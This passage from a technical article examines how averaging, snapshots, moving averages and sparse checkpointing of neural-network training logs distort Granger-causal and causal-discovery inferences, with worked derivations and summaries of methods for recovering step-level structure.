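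Barnett and Seth conclude that the time scale of a process should determine how often one records it. For training, this means comparing the checkpoint interval with the number of steps one quantity takes to respond to another. The length of the run doesn't matter. A spacing of 1,000 steps might be fine for two quantities that take 10,000 steps to respond to each other, but useless for two that respond within 50.

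Anderson and colleagues expect little distortion when the recording is fast enough. If a process has no fluctuations above some frequency, recording it at more than twice that frequency preserves nearly all its information, so they suggest that it should nearly preserve the Granger relations too. They propose this as a direction for research, not as a theorem. Researchers can't simply assume it holds for a training log, because the random choice of a batch at each step introduces fluctuations at the highest possible frequency.

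They also question whether a relation that changes with the interval is always a defect. A Granger relation at a coarse interval correctly describes prediction at that interval, and different mechanisms may matter for short-term and long-term forecasts. The coarse relation is enough for forecasting the next checkpoint from the last few, but deciding which quantity to hold back during training requires the relation at the level of steps.

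## Theory: what averaging over an interval does

An averaged log uses every step of the run, unlike a log that skips most of them, but it doesn't show when anything happened within each window, the block of steps being averaged. Inferring the direction of influence depends on that timing. Statisticians call replacing each block of consecutive values with their average or sum temporal aggregation.

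Suppose X is noise, with an independent value at every step, and Y copies X one step later. Snapshots of both at every 100th step show no relation, because each snapshot pairs two independent values of X. If the log instead records averages over 100-step windows, the averages of X and Y in the same window share 99 of their 100 values and have a correlation of 0.99. X's average shares only one value with Y's average in the next window, so that correlation is 0.01. Averaging preserves the evidence that X and Y are related, but nearly all of it appears as correlation within the same window, which doesn't show which one drives the other.

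Everything below is a derivation or a calculation from a simple model, not a measurement on a training run, except for a few simulations and one real dataset from published papers.

### Delay and smoothing

The values in a $k$-step average are, on average, $(k-1)/2$ steps old when the average is reported. This lag can make a cause appear to change after its effect. Suppose X jumps from 0 to 1 at step 980 and causes Y to jump from 0 to 1 at step 985. Every 100 steps, the log records the average of X over those steps and the current value of Y. At step 1,000, the logged value of Y is 1, but that of X is only 0.21, because X was 1 for just 21 of the 100 steps. With a threshold of 0.5, X appears to change at step 1,100, one report after Y.

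Averaging also smooths. It divides the variance of independent noise by $k$ and removes any cycle that fits into the window a whole number of times. It makes successive reports more alike, because the last steps of one window are right next to the first steps of the next. If a quantity keeps 90% of its value at each step, snapshots taken every 10 steps have a correlation of 0.35 with their predecessors, compared with 0.52 for 10-step averages.

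### Working's result for a random walk

The added correlation is easiest to see in a random walk, $x_t = x_{t-1} + e_t$, where each change is a fresh shock with variance 1. Past changes say nothing about future ones. Averages of the walk behave differently. The change from one $k$-step average to the next is a weighted sum of $2k-1$ shocks, whose weights rise from $1/k$ to 1 and fall back to $1/k$. Successive changes share $k-1$ of these shocks, and adding up the weights gives

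$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{2k^2+1}{3k}, \qquad \operatorname{Cov} = \frac{k^2-1}{6k}, \qquad \text{correlation} = \frac{k^2-1}{2(2k^2+1)}.$$

The correlation is zero for $k=1$, 0.167 for $k=2$ and 0.246 for $k=10$, and it approaches 1/4 as the window grows. *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (Working, 1960) is the classic reference for this effect. According to a San José State University page on the subject, in a daily average a disturbance just after midnight has 24 times the weight of one in the last hour of the day. The page recommends using values from a fixed point in each interval rather than averages.

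For 10-step averages, the changes have variance 6.7 and successive changes have covariance 1.65, so part of each change is predictable from earlier averages. The variance $v$ of the unpredictable part is the larger solution of $v + 1.65^2/v = 6.7$, which is about 6.27. Much of this error arises because the average is out of date, so any series with fresher information about the walk can reduce it.

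### When the effect looks like the cause

Let X be this random walk and let Y copy it one step later, so $Y_t = x_{t-1}$. X causes Y, with no effect in the other direction. The log records X as an average over each 10-step window and Y as a snapshot at the end of the window.

To predict the next average of X, one can start from the latest snapshot of Y, which equals $x_{10n-1}$. The difference between the two is

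$$\bar{x}_{n+1} - x_{10n-1} = e_{10n} + \sum_{j=1}^{10} \frac{11-j}{10}\, e_{10n+j},$$

with variance $1 + 3.85 = 4.85$. The earlier averages of X add a little information about $e_{10n}$, and using them as well brings the error variance down to 4.84. Y's past has cut it from 6.27 by about 23%.

In the true direction, from X to Y, the averages of X barely improve the prediction of Y. Ten shocks separate one snapshot of Y from the next, so predicting Y from its own past leaves an error variance of 10. X's latest average can help predict only the first of these shocks, $e_{10n}$, which it contains with a weight of one tenth. Including it lowers the error variance by about 0.1%, to 9.987.

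The Granger strength is thus 0.26 in the false direction and 0.0013 in the true one. With 100 reports, the strength times the number of reports is 26 in the false direction, far more than chance would normally produce. In the true direction, this product reaches 4 only after about 3,000 reports.

The table compares the four ways of logging X and Y. The percentages show how much the other quantity's past reduces the error variance, given an unlimited record. In the last two columns, Y copies X with independent noise of variance 1 at each step.

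| Log of X | Log of Y | X to Y (true) | Y to X (false) | X to Y, noisy copy | Y to X, noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Snapshot | 10% | 0 | 16% | 0 |
| Average | Average | 55% | 39% | 27% | 10% |
| Average | Snapshot | 0.1% | 23% | 3% | 14% |
| Snapshot | Average | 55% | 0 | 55% | 0 |

Snapshots of both cause and effect give the right direction of influence, as the rules for skipped steps predict for a model like this. If both are averaged, a one-way influence looks like feedback, because the difference between consecutive averages of X is one tenth of the change in X over the window. The two averages together therefore give information about X's value at the end of the window that neither gives alone. If only the effect is averaged, the direction is still right, but the influence looks much stronger than it does between snapshots.

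A longer window makes the reversal worse. With 100-step averages of X and an exact copy, Y's past reduces the error in predicting X by at least 44%, while the improvement in the true direction is practically zero. A longer delay between cause and effect weakens the reversal and can eliminate it. In the 10-step log, a delay of two steps still gives the wrong direction (9% against 1%), but with a delay of three steps the true direction is stronger (6% against 0.6%). For long windows, the switch happens at a delay of about 30% of the window. A log of 100-step averages would therefore show the correct direction for an influence that takes 50 steps to act, but not for one that takes 10.

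A researcher can check a logging setup for this problem by recording one quantity as both snapshots and window averages. In the random-walk example, snapshots of X at the end of each window reduce the error in predicting X's averages by 39%, while the averages don't help predict the snapshots. The snapshots therefore seem to drive the averages, even though both record the same quantity. Taking the snapshot in the middle of the window, to match the average's delay, overcorrects because the average then includes several steps after the snapshot. The average then improves the prediction of the next snapshot by 32%, while the snapshot improves the prediction of the next average by only 10%.

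Snapshots can also mislead, because the loss on a single batch is noisy. Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015), in *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, explain that two noisy measurements of the same signal help to predict each other even though neither influences the other. In the random-walk example, if X is logged as a snapshot with measurement noise of variance 10, as large as the variance of its real change over 10 steps, Y's past improves the prediction of X by 20%, while X's past improves the prediction of Y by only 0.9%. Averaging the noisy values of X would increase the false improvement in predicting X to at least 32%. Measuring the loss on a larger, fixed set of examples would reduce the noise without blurring the timing.

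Winkler and colleagues study a safeguard that repeats the analysis on the time-reversed record. If one quantity drives the other, its apparent lead should then shrink or reverse. They prove that this comparison finds the right direction for one-way influences in linear autoregressions without measurement noise. But it fails in the mixed log of averages and snapshots. When the record is reversed, the strength from Y to X falls from 0.26 to 0.13 and the strength from X to Y rises from 0.0013 to 1.0. By the safeguard's criterion, this change in lead wrongly confirms that Y drives X. The proof doesn't apply here, because averages of an autoregression don't follow a finite autoregression.

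### What training tools put in a row

Some training logs contain mixed rows like these, including the diagnostics from *The Order Is The Message*. If the averaged loss and the unaveraged weight norm in such a row drift like random walks and respond to each other within a few steps, the weight norm will tend to look like the cause, whether or not it is.

Many people train transformers with Hugging Face's Trainer program. The company's *Transformers documentation* describes a setting for the number of updates between log entries, which is 50 in its example, but the setting doesn't show whether the loss in an entry is an average. Owen asked about this on the company's forum, in *Is the reported loss averaged over logging steps*, and was told that it is the average since the beginning of training. A reply in another thread, *[trainer] 'train_loss' different from 'loss'*, cites the program's code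 and gives a different account, in which the loss at each logging step is also an average but is distinct from a final figure averaged over all steps.

Owen's log fits the second account better. The loss dropped sharply whenever a new pass through the data began. After 10,000 steps, the next 500 make up less than 5% of an average over all steps so far, so such an average could hardly jump.

Neither thread makes clear how the program logs the gradient norm. If it records only the latest step's norm alongside an averaged loss, every row has the form that produced the reversal, and the gradient norm will tend to look like a cause of changes in the loss. These conventions can change between versions, so anyone analysing a log should check the code that produced it.

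Dashboards can distort the data further by smoothing curves or plotting only some of the points. For causal analysis, exporting the original values is better than using the plotted curve.

### Moving averages

A moving average has a new value at every step, so its windows overlap and its successive values are even more alike than the averages of separate blocks. The San José State page covers two-step moving averages of a random walk, where each change is half of one shock plus half of the next, so successive changes have a correlation of 1/2. For a window of $w$ steps, the correlation is $(w-1)/w$.

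The most common kind for training curves is the exponential moving average,

$$m_t = \alpha\, m_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, x_t,$$

which gives older values less and less weight. Its values are on average $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ steps old, which is 9 steps for $\alpha = 0.9$ and 99 steps for $\alpha = 0.99$. In principle this smoothing does no harm if the log keeps every step. One can recover the original exactly from $x_t = (m_t - \alpha m_{t-1})/(1-\alpha)$, so the past of the smoothed series contains the same information as the past of the original. All the Granger strengths stay the same, even if only one of the series is smoothed. A regression needs enough past values to undo the smoothing, though, and rounding in the log can limit how well it does so.

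The harm comes from smoothing a series and then thinning it. Suppose X is a random walk that drives Y, and a tool smooths X with $\alpha = 0.9$, then keeps every tenth value along with the unsmoothed value of Y at that step. Y's past now improves the prediction of the smoothed X by 11%, while the smoothed X's past improves the prediction of Y by 0.4%.

Centred moving averages are worse, because they use future values. If Y copies X one step later and someone smooths Y over five steps, from two before to two after, the smoothed value at step $t$ contains $x_{t+1}$. Together with X's own past, this smoothed value predicts the next value of X perfectly. A centred average can make a plot easier to read, but it is unsuitable for any test of what came first.

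### Linear influences and long windows

The examples so far use a known model. Whether one can work backwards from averages to the step-level influences is a harder question, and Gong, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Discovery from Temporally Aggregated Time Series*, answer it for linear systems. They show that averages of the vector autoregression from the previous section follow

$$\bar{x}_n = A^k\, \bar{x}_{n-1} + u_n.$$

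Averaging gives the same matrix power, $A^k$, as skipping steps, but the noise $u_n$ now mixes shocks from two successive windows. This makes the noise correlated from one reported average to the next, so an ordinary autoregression is the wrong model for the averages. Even with a model that allows for the shared shocks, we can be sure of recovering only $A^k$, not $A$.

$A$ is usually not identifiable if the noise is normally distributed. Gong and colleagues prove that it is identifiable with non-normal noise if the window length is known, the shocks to different quantities are independent, there is no hidden common cause, and the system is stable, so that the effect of any shock dies out. They also assume either that no quantity's influence on itself exceeds 1 or that the noise has an asymmetric distribution.

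The shape of the noise matters because $u_n$ mixes $2k-1$ successive sets of shocks with weights that depend on $A$. Many different mixtures have the same distribution when the shocks are normal, but otherwise the mixture is unique up to the order and scale of its parts, and the known pattern of the weights then gives $A$. Training logs have an advantage here because the window length is a setting of the program. Hidden common causes are a more serious obstacle, because a log contains only a few summaries of a very large state.

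The number of mixed shocks grows with the window, so Gong and colleagues recommend a different approach for windows longer than about six steps. Averaging both sides of the model over a window gives

$$\bar{x}_n = A\,\bar{x}_n + \bar{e}_n + \frac{1}{k}\, A\,(x_{(n-1)k} - x_{nk}).$$

The last term comes from the two ends of the window. In a stable system, its variance shrinks like $1/k^2$, while the variance of the averaged noise shrinks only like $1/k$. We can therefore ignore the last term for long windows, which leaves $\bar{x}_n = A\bar{x}_n + \bar{e}_n$. Every influence now appears to act within a single report.

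This is why averaging over a long window makes a time series look like a set of independent samples and makes lagged influences look simultaneous. For the quantity that keeps 90% of its value per step, the correlation between successive averages falls from 0.52 with 10-step windows to 0.05 with 100-step windows and 0.005 with 1,000-step windows.

Averaging also changes the strengths of the effects. In the same-time equation, the coefficient for the effect of X on Y is $A_{YX}/(1-A_{YY})$, the total effect that builds up if X stays higher by one unit. An effect of 0.1 per step on a quantity that keeps 90% of its value each step appears as 1.0. For the overshooting quantity of the previous section, with a true effect of +1 and a persistence of −0.8, the coefficient is 0.56. Long averages preserve the sign of that effect, whereas skipping every other step reversed it.

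Whether a window counts as long depends on how quickly the quantities lose their dependence on past values. If a quantity keeps 90% of its value per step, the ignored term has 9% of the variance of the averaged noise in a 100-step window. If it keeps 99.9%, as a slowly changing weight norm might, the ignored term has 95% of that variance in the same window and the approximation fails, as it does for a random walk at every window length.

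Gong and colleagues tested the long-window method on simulated averages. From 10-step windows, they estimated coefficients of 0.51 and 2.03, close to the formula's 0.5 and 2. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the example violates their own stability condition. Its matrix, with rows (0.8, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.7), has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so some shocks never die out and the argument for ignoring the last term doesn't apply. Using real daily averages of temperature and ozone, they estimated an influence of 0.65 in both directions, although temperature drives ozone and not the reverse. They suspect that the window was too short.

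*On the Three Demons in Causality in Finance* (2024) presents the long-window result as an advantage, because it allows researchers to apply methods for independent samples directly to averaged financial data. But if the averages are normally distributed, those methods can't identify which of two quantities is the cause from those quantities alone, because whenever Y is a multiple of X plus independent normal noise, X is also a multiple of Y plus independent normal noise. And averages of many independent shocks are approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the individual shocks.

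*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* (Fan, Gong and Zhang, 2024) tests how quickly this becomes a problem. Data were simulated from $Y = 2X + \text{noise}$ with uniformly distributed noise, and the values were summed over windows of 1 to 100 steps. A standard method that relies on non-normal noise to infer causal direction was then given 10,000 of these sums. It was right nearly every time for the shortest windows, but its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, as the windows grew from 3 to 30 steps.

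The method therefore needs windows long enough for lagged effects to look simultaneous, but short enough for the averaged noise to stay detectably non-normal. Often no window meets both requirements. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a normal one, shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ when $k$ independent shocks are averaged. For uniform noise, it goes from −1.2 for a single step to −0.012 for an average over 100 steps. Noise with rare, very large spikes would stay detectably non-normal over longer windows, which might help with some training logs.

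If the quantities form feedback loops, several sets of same-time influences can fit the averages equally well, even with non-normal noise. When the loops don't share any quantities, Gong and colleagues get a single answer by choosing the most stable solution.

### Nonlinear influences

In a linear system, the total effect over a window depends only on the total of the cause, apart from effects at the ends of the window. This is not true of nonlinear responses such as gradient clipping. With a clipping limit of 1, gradient norms of 1.0 and 1.0 average 1.0 both before and after clipping. Norms of 0.5 and 1.5 also average 1.0 before clipping, but 0.75 afterwards. The average norm before clipping therefore doesn't determine the average after it, even though each step follows an exact rule.

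Fan and colleagues work out when a nonlinear relation between averages can still have the form that direction-finding methods assume, a function of the cause plus independent noise. Suppose that at each step $Y_t = f(X_t) + \text{noise}$. One can always write the total of Y as its expected value given the total of X, plus a remainder. The remainder must be independent of X's total, which requires

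$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(X_i) \,\middle|\, \sum_{i=1}^{k} X_i = T\right)$$

to be the same for every $T$. Windows with the same total can differ in how X was spread over the steps, and the resulting spread in Y must not depend on the size of the total.

Linear effects always meet this condition, because the variance is zero. Whether other effects meet it depends on how X is distributed. If the values of X are independent and normal, $f(x) = x^2$ meets it, because the spread of the values around their average is independent of that average. $f(x) = x^3$ does not meet it, because over two steps the variance grows with the square of the total.

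*On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in biology, where a measurement combines many cells instead of many steps. It finds that consistency is guaranteed only for affine (straight-line) relations, and only if the aggregation is linear. Sums and means are linear, but medians and maximums are not. A log of the maximum gradient norm since the last entry therefore has no such guarantee, even if every relation is affine.

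Nonlinearity also interferes with a common test for an intermediate cause. Suppose X acts on Z only through Y. At individual steps, X and Z are independent given Y, and researchers use this to rule out a direct influence. When the data are averages, conditioning on the average of Y isn't enough, because the individual values of Y still connect X to Z. The test can then indicate a direct influence that doesn't exist.

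Fan and colleagues simulated this with sums over two steps and 1,000 samples per run. If either link was linear, their test detected a leftover connection between X and Z in 5% of runs, the expected rate of false alarms. If both links were nonlinear, it detected one in 58% of runs. Averaging is less of a problem for two separate causes of a common effect, because they remain independent even if their effects are nonlinear.

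The proof requires more than one linear link, which alone would be a mild requirement. When the linear link runs from Y to Z, for instance, Z may depend only on the current Y and fresh noise, not on its own previous value. Most summaries of a training run change gradually, so they would not meet this condition. For linear systems in which quantities do depend on their own past values, the support comes from the long-window argument of Gong and colleagues.

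Even a correct graph of influences between averages may not predict what an intervention would do. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023) caution in *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* that graphs without time lags do not always allow predictions about interventions that agree with the underlying process. In the clipping example, an intervention could reduce the average gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.8 in many ways. If the norms start at 0.5 and 1.5, shrinking both by a fifth lowers the average after clipping from 0.75 to 0.70, but shrinking only the larger one to 1.1 leaves that average at 0.75.

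## Recovering step-level structure from sparse records: methods and simulation tests

If the linear model of the earlier sections holds, a long enough record of existing checkpoints gives $A^k$, the influences over $k$ steps. Recovering $A$, the influences over one step, requires taking a $k$-th root of that matrix, and a matrix can have several $k$-th roots.

Take the earlier example in which X raises Y by 1 at each step, X keeps half of its value, and Y overshoots with a persistence of −0.8. In a record of every second step, the effect of X on Y appears to be −0.3. Four step-level systems produce exactly these two-step influences:

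| X keeps | Y keeps | Effect of X on Y | Same-time covariance if the shocks are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.23 | −0.12 |

The recorded noises have a covariance of 0.5, which leaves only the systems with effects of 1 and −1. They differ only in that every sign is reversed, and if the noise is symmetric, we can't distinguish them using records spaced an even number of steps apart. Choosing between them requires a further assumption, for instance that X doesn't flip its sign from step to step.

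The methods below differ mainly in the extra information they use to narrow down the candidate step-level structures. The evidence for them comes from proofs, simulations and a few datasets on brains and rivers. None of the papers tests its method on a training run.

### What the shape of the noise adds

Sometimes the covariance doesn't narrow down the step-level structure at all. In the earlier two-quantity loop, where X drives Y with strength 0.5 and Y drives X with strength 0.8, $A^2$ is 0.4 times the identity matrix, which has infinitely many square roots. If the noise is normal, a model in which X and Y don't affect each other also fits the record perfectly.

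Suppose instead that every shock is either +1 or −1, with equal probability. Between two recorded steps, X receives its own latest shock plus 0.8 times the previous shock to Y. The part of X that can't be predicted from its recorded past is therefore always 1.8, 0.2, −0.2 or −1.8. An unconnected X that keeps 63% of its value per step can't produce this set of values, whatever the distribution of its shocks. The corresponding values for Y are ±1.5 and ±0.5. Both sets of values, together with the factor 0.4, leave only two possible loops, one with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 and the other with strengths of −0.8 and −0.5. Shocks with an asymmetric distribution would also determine the sign.

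The same idea applies to real shocks, which rarely take just two values. The surprises in a sparse record mix $k$ successive sets of shocks with the weights $I, A, A^2, \dots, A^{k-1}$. As with averages, non-normal shocks rule out most of the weights that would otherwise fit. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables*, credit Gong and colleagues (2015) and Tank, Fox and Shojaie (2019) with showing that linear systems are identifiable from subsampled data. The 2015 method relies on non-normal noise. The 2019 paper also covers series recorded at mixed frequencies, which are usual in training, where the loss curve is dense and circuit scores are sparse. This approach recovers the matrix $A$ itself, so it gives the sizes and signs of the influences as well as the arrows.

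Long gaps weaken this information, just as long averaging windows do. If a quantity keeps 90% of its value per step, the excess kurtosis of its surprises at a spacing of 10 steps is 13% of that of a single shock. At longer spacings it levels off at about 10%, because the older shocks have died out. For a quantity that keeps 99.9% per step, the figure is 0.13% at a spacing of 1,000 steps. If the single shocks had an excess kurtosis of 3, that of the recorded surprises would be 0.004, far below the sampling error of about 0.4 with 150 checkpoints.

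Many researchers avoid the root problem by keeping the coarse spacing and adding influences within a recorded interval to explain the same-time dependence. An example from Winkler and colleagues shows that very different models can then produce the same statistics. In the first model, X keeps 70% of its value, Y keeps 90%, past values of X lower Y by 0.12, and the noises have a correlation of 0.6. Exactly the same statistics arise if X raises Y by 0.6 within the interval and lowers it by 0.54 in the next, or if Y raises X by 0.6 within the interval, in which case the lagged influences run in both directions. They also arise if X and Y are two different blends of hidden signals that don't affect each other. Non-normal shocks can again help to choose among the models, but the chosen model would describe influences between recorded intervals, which the earlier examples show can be far from the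 step-level ones.

### Continuous time

Another approach treats the process as continuous. The model becomes $dx = Rx\,dt + \text{noise}$, where a matrix $R$ of rates replaces $A$, and the influences over an interval $h$ are $e^{Rh}$. The researcher estimates $e^{Rh}$ from the record, takes its logarithm, and divides by $h$ to get $R$. If the eigenvalues of the estimated matrix are positive and distinct, only one real $R$ fits.

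Oscillations spoil this. Suppose that X raises Y, Y lowers X, and both die out at the same rate:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}-r&-\omega\\ \omega&-r\end{pmatrix},\qquad e^{Rh}=e^{-rh}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega h&-\sin\omega h\\ \sin\omega h&\cos\omega h\end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing $\omega h$ by a full turn doesn't change its cosine or sine. If one cycle takes 400 steps and checkpoints are 100 steps apart, the system makes a quarter turn between checkpoints. A system with a cycle of about 133 steps that turns the other way makes three quarters of a turn and ends up in the same place, but in that system X *lowers* Y and Y *raises* X. If the two quantities have independent noise of equal size, the noise in the record is also the same for both systems. Telling them apart then requires an outside assumption, such as that no cycle is shorter than two recording intervals.

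Continuous-time models also exclude some systems. A persistence of −0.8, as in the overshooting example, has no counterpart in such a model, because no real rate matrix can turn a single positive value negative without the value passing through zero. Someone who used a continuous model for that example would choose the system with positive persistences and conclude that X lowers Y by 0.23 per step. Training proceeds in discrete steps, so whether a continuous model suits it depends on how smoothly the quantities change.

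Roots and logarithms both amplify errors. In the earlier example, where X drives Y with strength 0.1 and both keep 90% of their value at each step, only 0.5% of X is left after 50 steps. With 200 records, the estimate of that 0.5% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The estimate will be negative nearly half the time, and then there is usually no real root or logarithm.

### Uneven gaps

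If the gaps between records vary, the root problem can disappear. Suppose the record contains some pairs of values two steps apart and others three steps apart. It then gives both $A^2$ and $A^3$, and

$$A = A^3\,(A^2)^{-1},$$

provided $A^2$ has an inverse. In the two-quantity loop, $A^3$ is simply $0.4A$, so dividing by 0.4 reveals the loop even with normal noise. Gaps of 100 and 101 steps would also be enough on paper. But a quantity that keeps 99.9% of its value per step keeps 90.5% over 100 steps and 90.4% over 101, and the estimates would have to be precise enough to tell these apart.

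Two recent methods for irregular records fill in the missing values. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ITSY*, use a linear model with influences both within a step and from one step to the next. They combine the two into a single-step matrix $P$ and predict across a gap of $i$ steps with $P^i$. The program starts from a guess for the influences, fills each gap with predictions, compares its predictions with the next observed values, and adjusts the influences to reduce the error. It uses filled-in values to predict later ones but measures error only against observed values. It outputs one graph of same-step influences and another of lagged influences, both with strengths.

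Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated brain-scan data after removing values at random. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that it reports (1 is perfect). It also gives the number of changes needed to turn the reported graph into the true one. PCMCI+ uses independence tests, and NTS-NOTEARS fits nonlinear models to complete data.

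| Values missing | Brain regions | F1: ITSY | F1: NTS-NOTEARS | F1: PCMCI+ | Changes: ITSY | Changes: PCMCI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 7.06 | 6.88 |
| 30% | 10 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 14.10 | 13.40 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 7.94 | 8.06 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 19.6 | 16.8 |

ITSY has the best F1 score in all four settings, but PCMCI+'s graphs need fewer changes to match the true graph in three of them. The number of changes can be misleading. With ten regions and half the values missing, DYNOTEARS found almost none of the real links (F1 of 0.05), yet its graph needed only 20.4 changes, barely more than ITSY's.

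Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees*, fill the gaps using the current estimate of the causal graph, estimate a new graph from the completed data, remove weak links, and repeat. Their model allows nonlinear influences from several time steps back, and it returns a graph with a lag for each link. They prove that the procedure finds the true graph with unlimited data if the assumptions hold, including that there is no hidden common cause and that the gaps don't depend on the missing values. On CausalRivers, a benchmark of river measurements, it reached an F1 score of 0.463, against 0.414 for the best competing method. A graph with this score is still wrong about many of its links.

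Li and colleagues also warn against moving irregular records onto a coarse common grid. If one quantity is measured on 10 January and its effect on 20 January, a monthly grid records them as simultaneous, and a method may then infer the causal direction backwards. Rounding the steps of a loss log to the nearest checkpoint carries the same risk.

Checkpoints are much sparser than the data in these simulations, where Xu and colleagues removed at most 70% of the values. If 70% of steps are missing at random, about 9% of neighbouring pairs of steps are still complete, so the data contain direct evidence about single steps. Keeping a random 0.1% of a run of 143,000 steps would leave 143 checkpoints and, on average, 0.14 neighbouring pairs. Regular skipping leaves no neighbouring pairs, and Xu and colleagues treat it as a special case and refer to other work for its difficulties.

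### Solvers that return every graph that fits

Knowing which arrows exist, without their strengths, may be enough. Danks and Plis first studied this version of the problem, and Hyttinen and colleagues turned it into a task for a general-purpose logic solver. The researcher first draws a graph of the sparse record, with an arrow from X to Y if X's previous value helps to predict Y given the previous values of everything else, and a two-headed arrow between them if their values at the same time remain dependent given the entire previous record. The solver then searches for step-level graphs that would produce this graph under the path rule described earlier, and returns all of them or as many as requested. If the spacing $k$ is unknown, the solver tries a range of values, such as 1 to 5.

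The case of two quantities can be worked out by hand. There are 16 possible step-level graphs, counting an arrow from a quantity to itself when it depends on its own previous value. At a spacing of two steps, these produce 11 different sparse graphs, and eight of the 16 can be recovered uniquely. If we know that both quantities depend on their own previous values, as most training summaries do, the sparse graph determines the step-level graph at any spacing.

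With three quantities that have memory, whether a direct link can be detected depends on the spacing of the records. Suppose X drives Y and Y drives Z, and we want to know whether X also acts on Z directly. At a spacing of two steps, the sparse graph has a two-headed arrow between X and Z only if the direct link exists. At three steps or more, the sparse graph is the same with or without the direct link, so the solver returns both possible step-level graphs.

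Feedback makes step-level structure harder to recover. If every quantity affects every other, directly or through intermediates, then at a long enough spacing the sparse graph contains every possible arrow. For three quantities with memory, 18 different step-level graphs produce this same sparse graph, and for four, 1,606 do. Feedback is common in training, so at typical checkpoint spacings a solver will often show little more than that the quantities belong to the same loop.

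Hyttinen and colleagues infer from the rule that if the sparse graph has no two-headed arrows, which mark same-time dependence, each quantity affects at most one quantity at the step level, counting itself. A quantity with memory affects itself, so it can't affect any other. If all the quantities have memory, a complete lack of same-time dependence in a sparse record would therefore be evidence that none of them influences another. This inference holds for any spacing above one step.

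Finding even one fitting graph can be slow. Hyttinen and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for any fixed spacing of two or more, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In simulations at a spacing of two, their solver handled graphs of 65 quantities within an hour, while the previous method handled 35. The task was to list up to 1,000 solutions, and each graph contained 10% of the possible arrows.

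Those tests supplied the correct sparse graph. When it has to be estimated from data, some of its arrows will be wrong, and often no step-level graph fits. Hyttinen and colleagues then give every arrow, present or absent, a weight $w_e$ for how reliable it is, and minimise the total weight of the disagreements,

$$f(G,k)=\sum_{e\in H,\; e\notin G^k} w_e \;+ \sum_{e\notin H,\; e\in G^k} w_e,$$

where $H$ is the estimated sparse graph and $G^k$ is the one that the candidate $G$ would produce. They simulated 100 linear systems of six quantities, with 200 records each at a spacing of two, and report good accuracy for suitable settings of the tests. Weights based on the strength of the evidence worked better than equal weights. They were also faster, taking seconds instead of tens of minutes for seven quantities. Even with 1,000 records, however, the largest systems they solved to the optimum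 had 12 quantities, a long way from 65.

Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming*, build on a 2023 version of the solver that handled more than 100 quantities but performed poorly on noisy data. Their program keeps all near-optimal solutions and favours graphs with a realistic number of arrows for brains. It can also start from the output of other causal methods. Used this way on simulated brain scans, it raised the F1 score by 12% on average.

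On 300 random graphs at spacings of two to four, the program returned sets of about 50 solutions. The solution with the lowest objective value was not always the most accurate, so Abavisani and colleagues assume that a user can pick the best of them. This is possible in a simulation, where the candidates can be compared with the true graph, but nobody knows the true graph for a training run, and there is no established figure for how densely the quantities in a network influence one another. Abavisani and colleagues add that errors in the estimated sparse graph may grow when the solver translates them to single steps.

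### Later values as proxies for skipped ones

Liu and colleagues try to separate a direct influence from one that passes through skipped values of another variable, which the solver can't do. They use the fact that a skipped value usually affects later recorded ones. If X depends on its own past values, X at the next checkpoint is a noisy copy of X at the steps just before it, and can serve as a proxy for them.

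Let $a$ be a value of the possible cause at one checkpoint and $b$ a value of the effect at the next. Suppose that the cause acts only through a hidden intermediate $m$, and that $m'$ is the recorded proxy for $m$. Then

$$P(b\mid a)=\sum_m P(b\mid m)\,P(m\mid a),\qquad P(m'\mid a)=\sum_m P(m'\mid m)\,P(m\mid a).$$

If the proxy is informative enough, one can solve the second equation for $P(m\mid a)$ and substitute the result into the first. This makes $P(b\mid a)$ a linear combination of the probabilities $P(m'\mid a)$, with weights that don't depend on $a$. If no such weights exist, the intermediate can't account for the whole effect, and there must be a direct influence.

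The method first draws the graph of the sparse record, as the solver does. It keeps a pair of quantities as a candidate only if the graph contains both an arrow and a two-headed arrow between them. If an indirect route could explain a candidate, the method lists the possible intermediates one step after the checkpoint, including the cause's own next value. It then runs the test, using the intermediates' values at the next checkpoint as proxies. It returns a single graph of direct influences, without lags or strengths. The method allows nonlinear influences and an unknown $k$.

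Liu and colleagues assume that each step depends only on the one before it, that influences stay constant over time, that there is no hidden common cause, and that every quantity depends on its own previous value. Their proof and algorithm also cover only graphs without loops between different quantities, which excludes the feedback typical of training.

The theorem also seems to need a further condition. In one counterexample, three quantities each keep 90% of their value per step, with normal noise of variance 1. The first drives the second, the second drives the third, and the first also drives the third directly, each with strength 0.1. In a record of every third step, the first quantity's next recorded value has a coefficient of 0.73 on its current value and a noise variance of 2.47. The third quantity's next recorded value has a coefficient of only 0.27 on the first's current value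 and a noise variance of 2.55. Shrinking the first quantity's later value to 37% and adding noise therefore gives exactly the same distribution as the third quantity's later value, for every starting value. The linear relation holds, so the criterion wrongly rules out a direct influence even though all the stated assumptions are met. This will happen precisely when the quantities change slowly and affect each other weakly.

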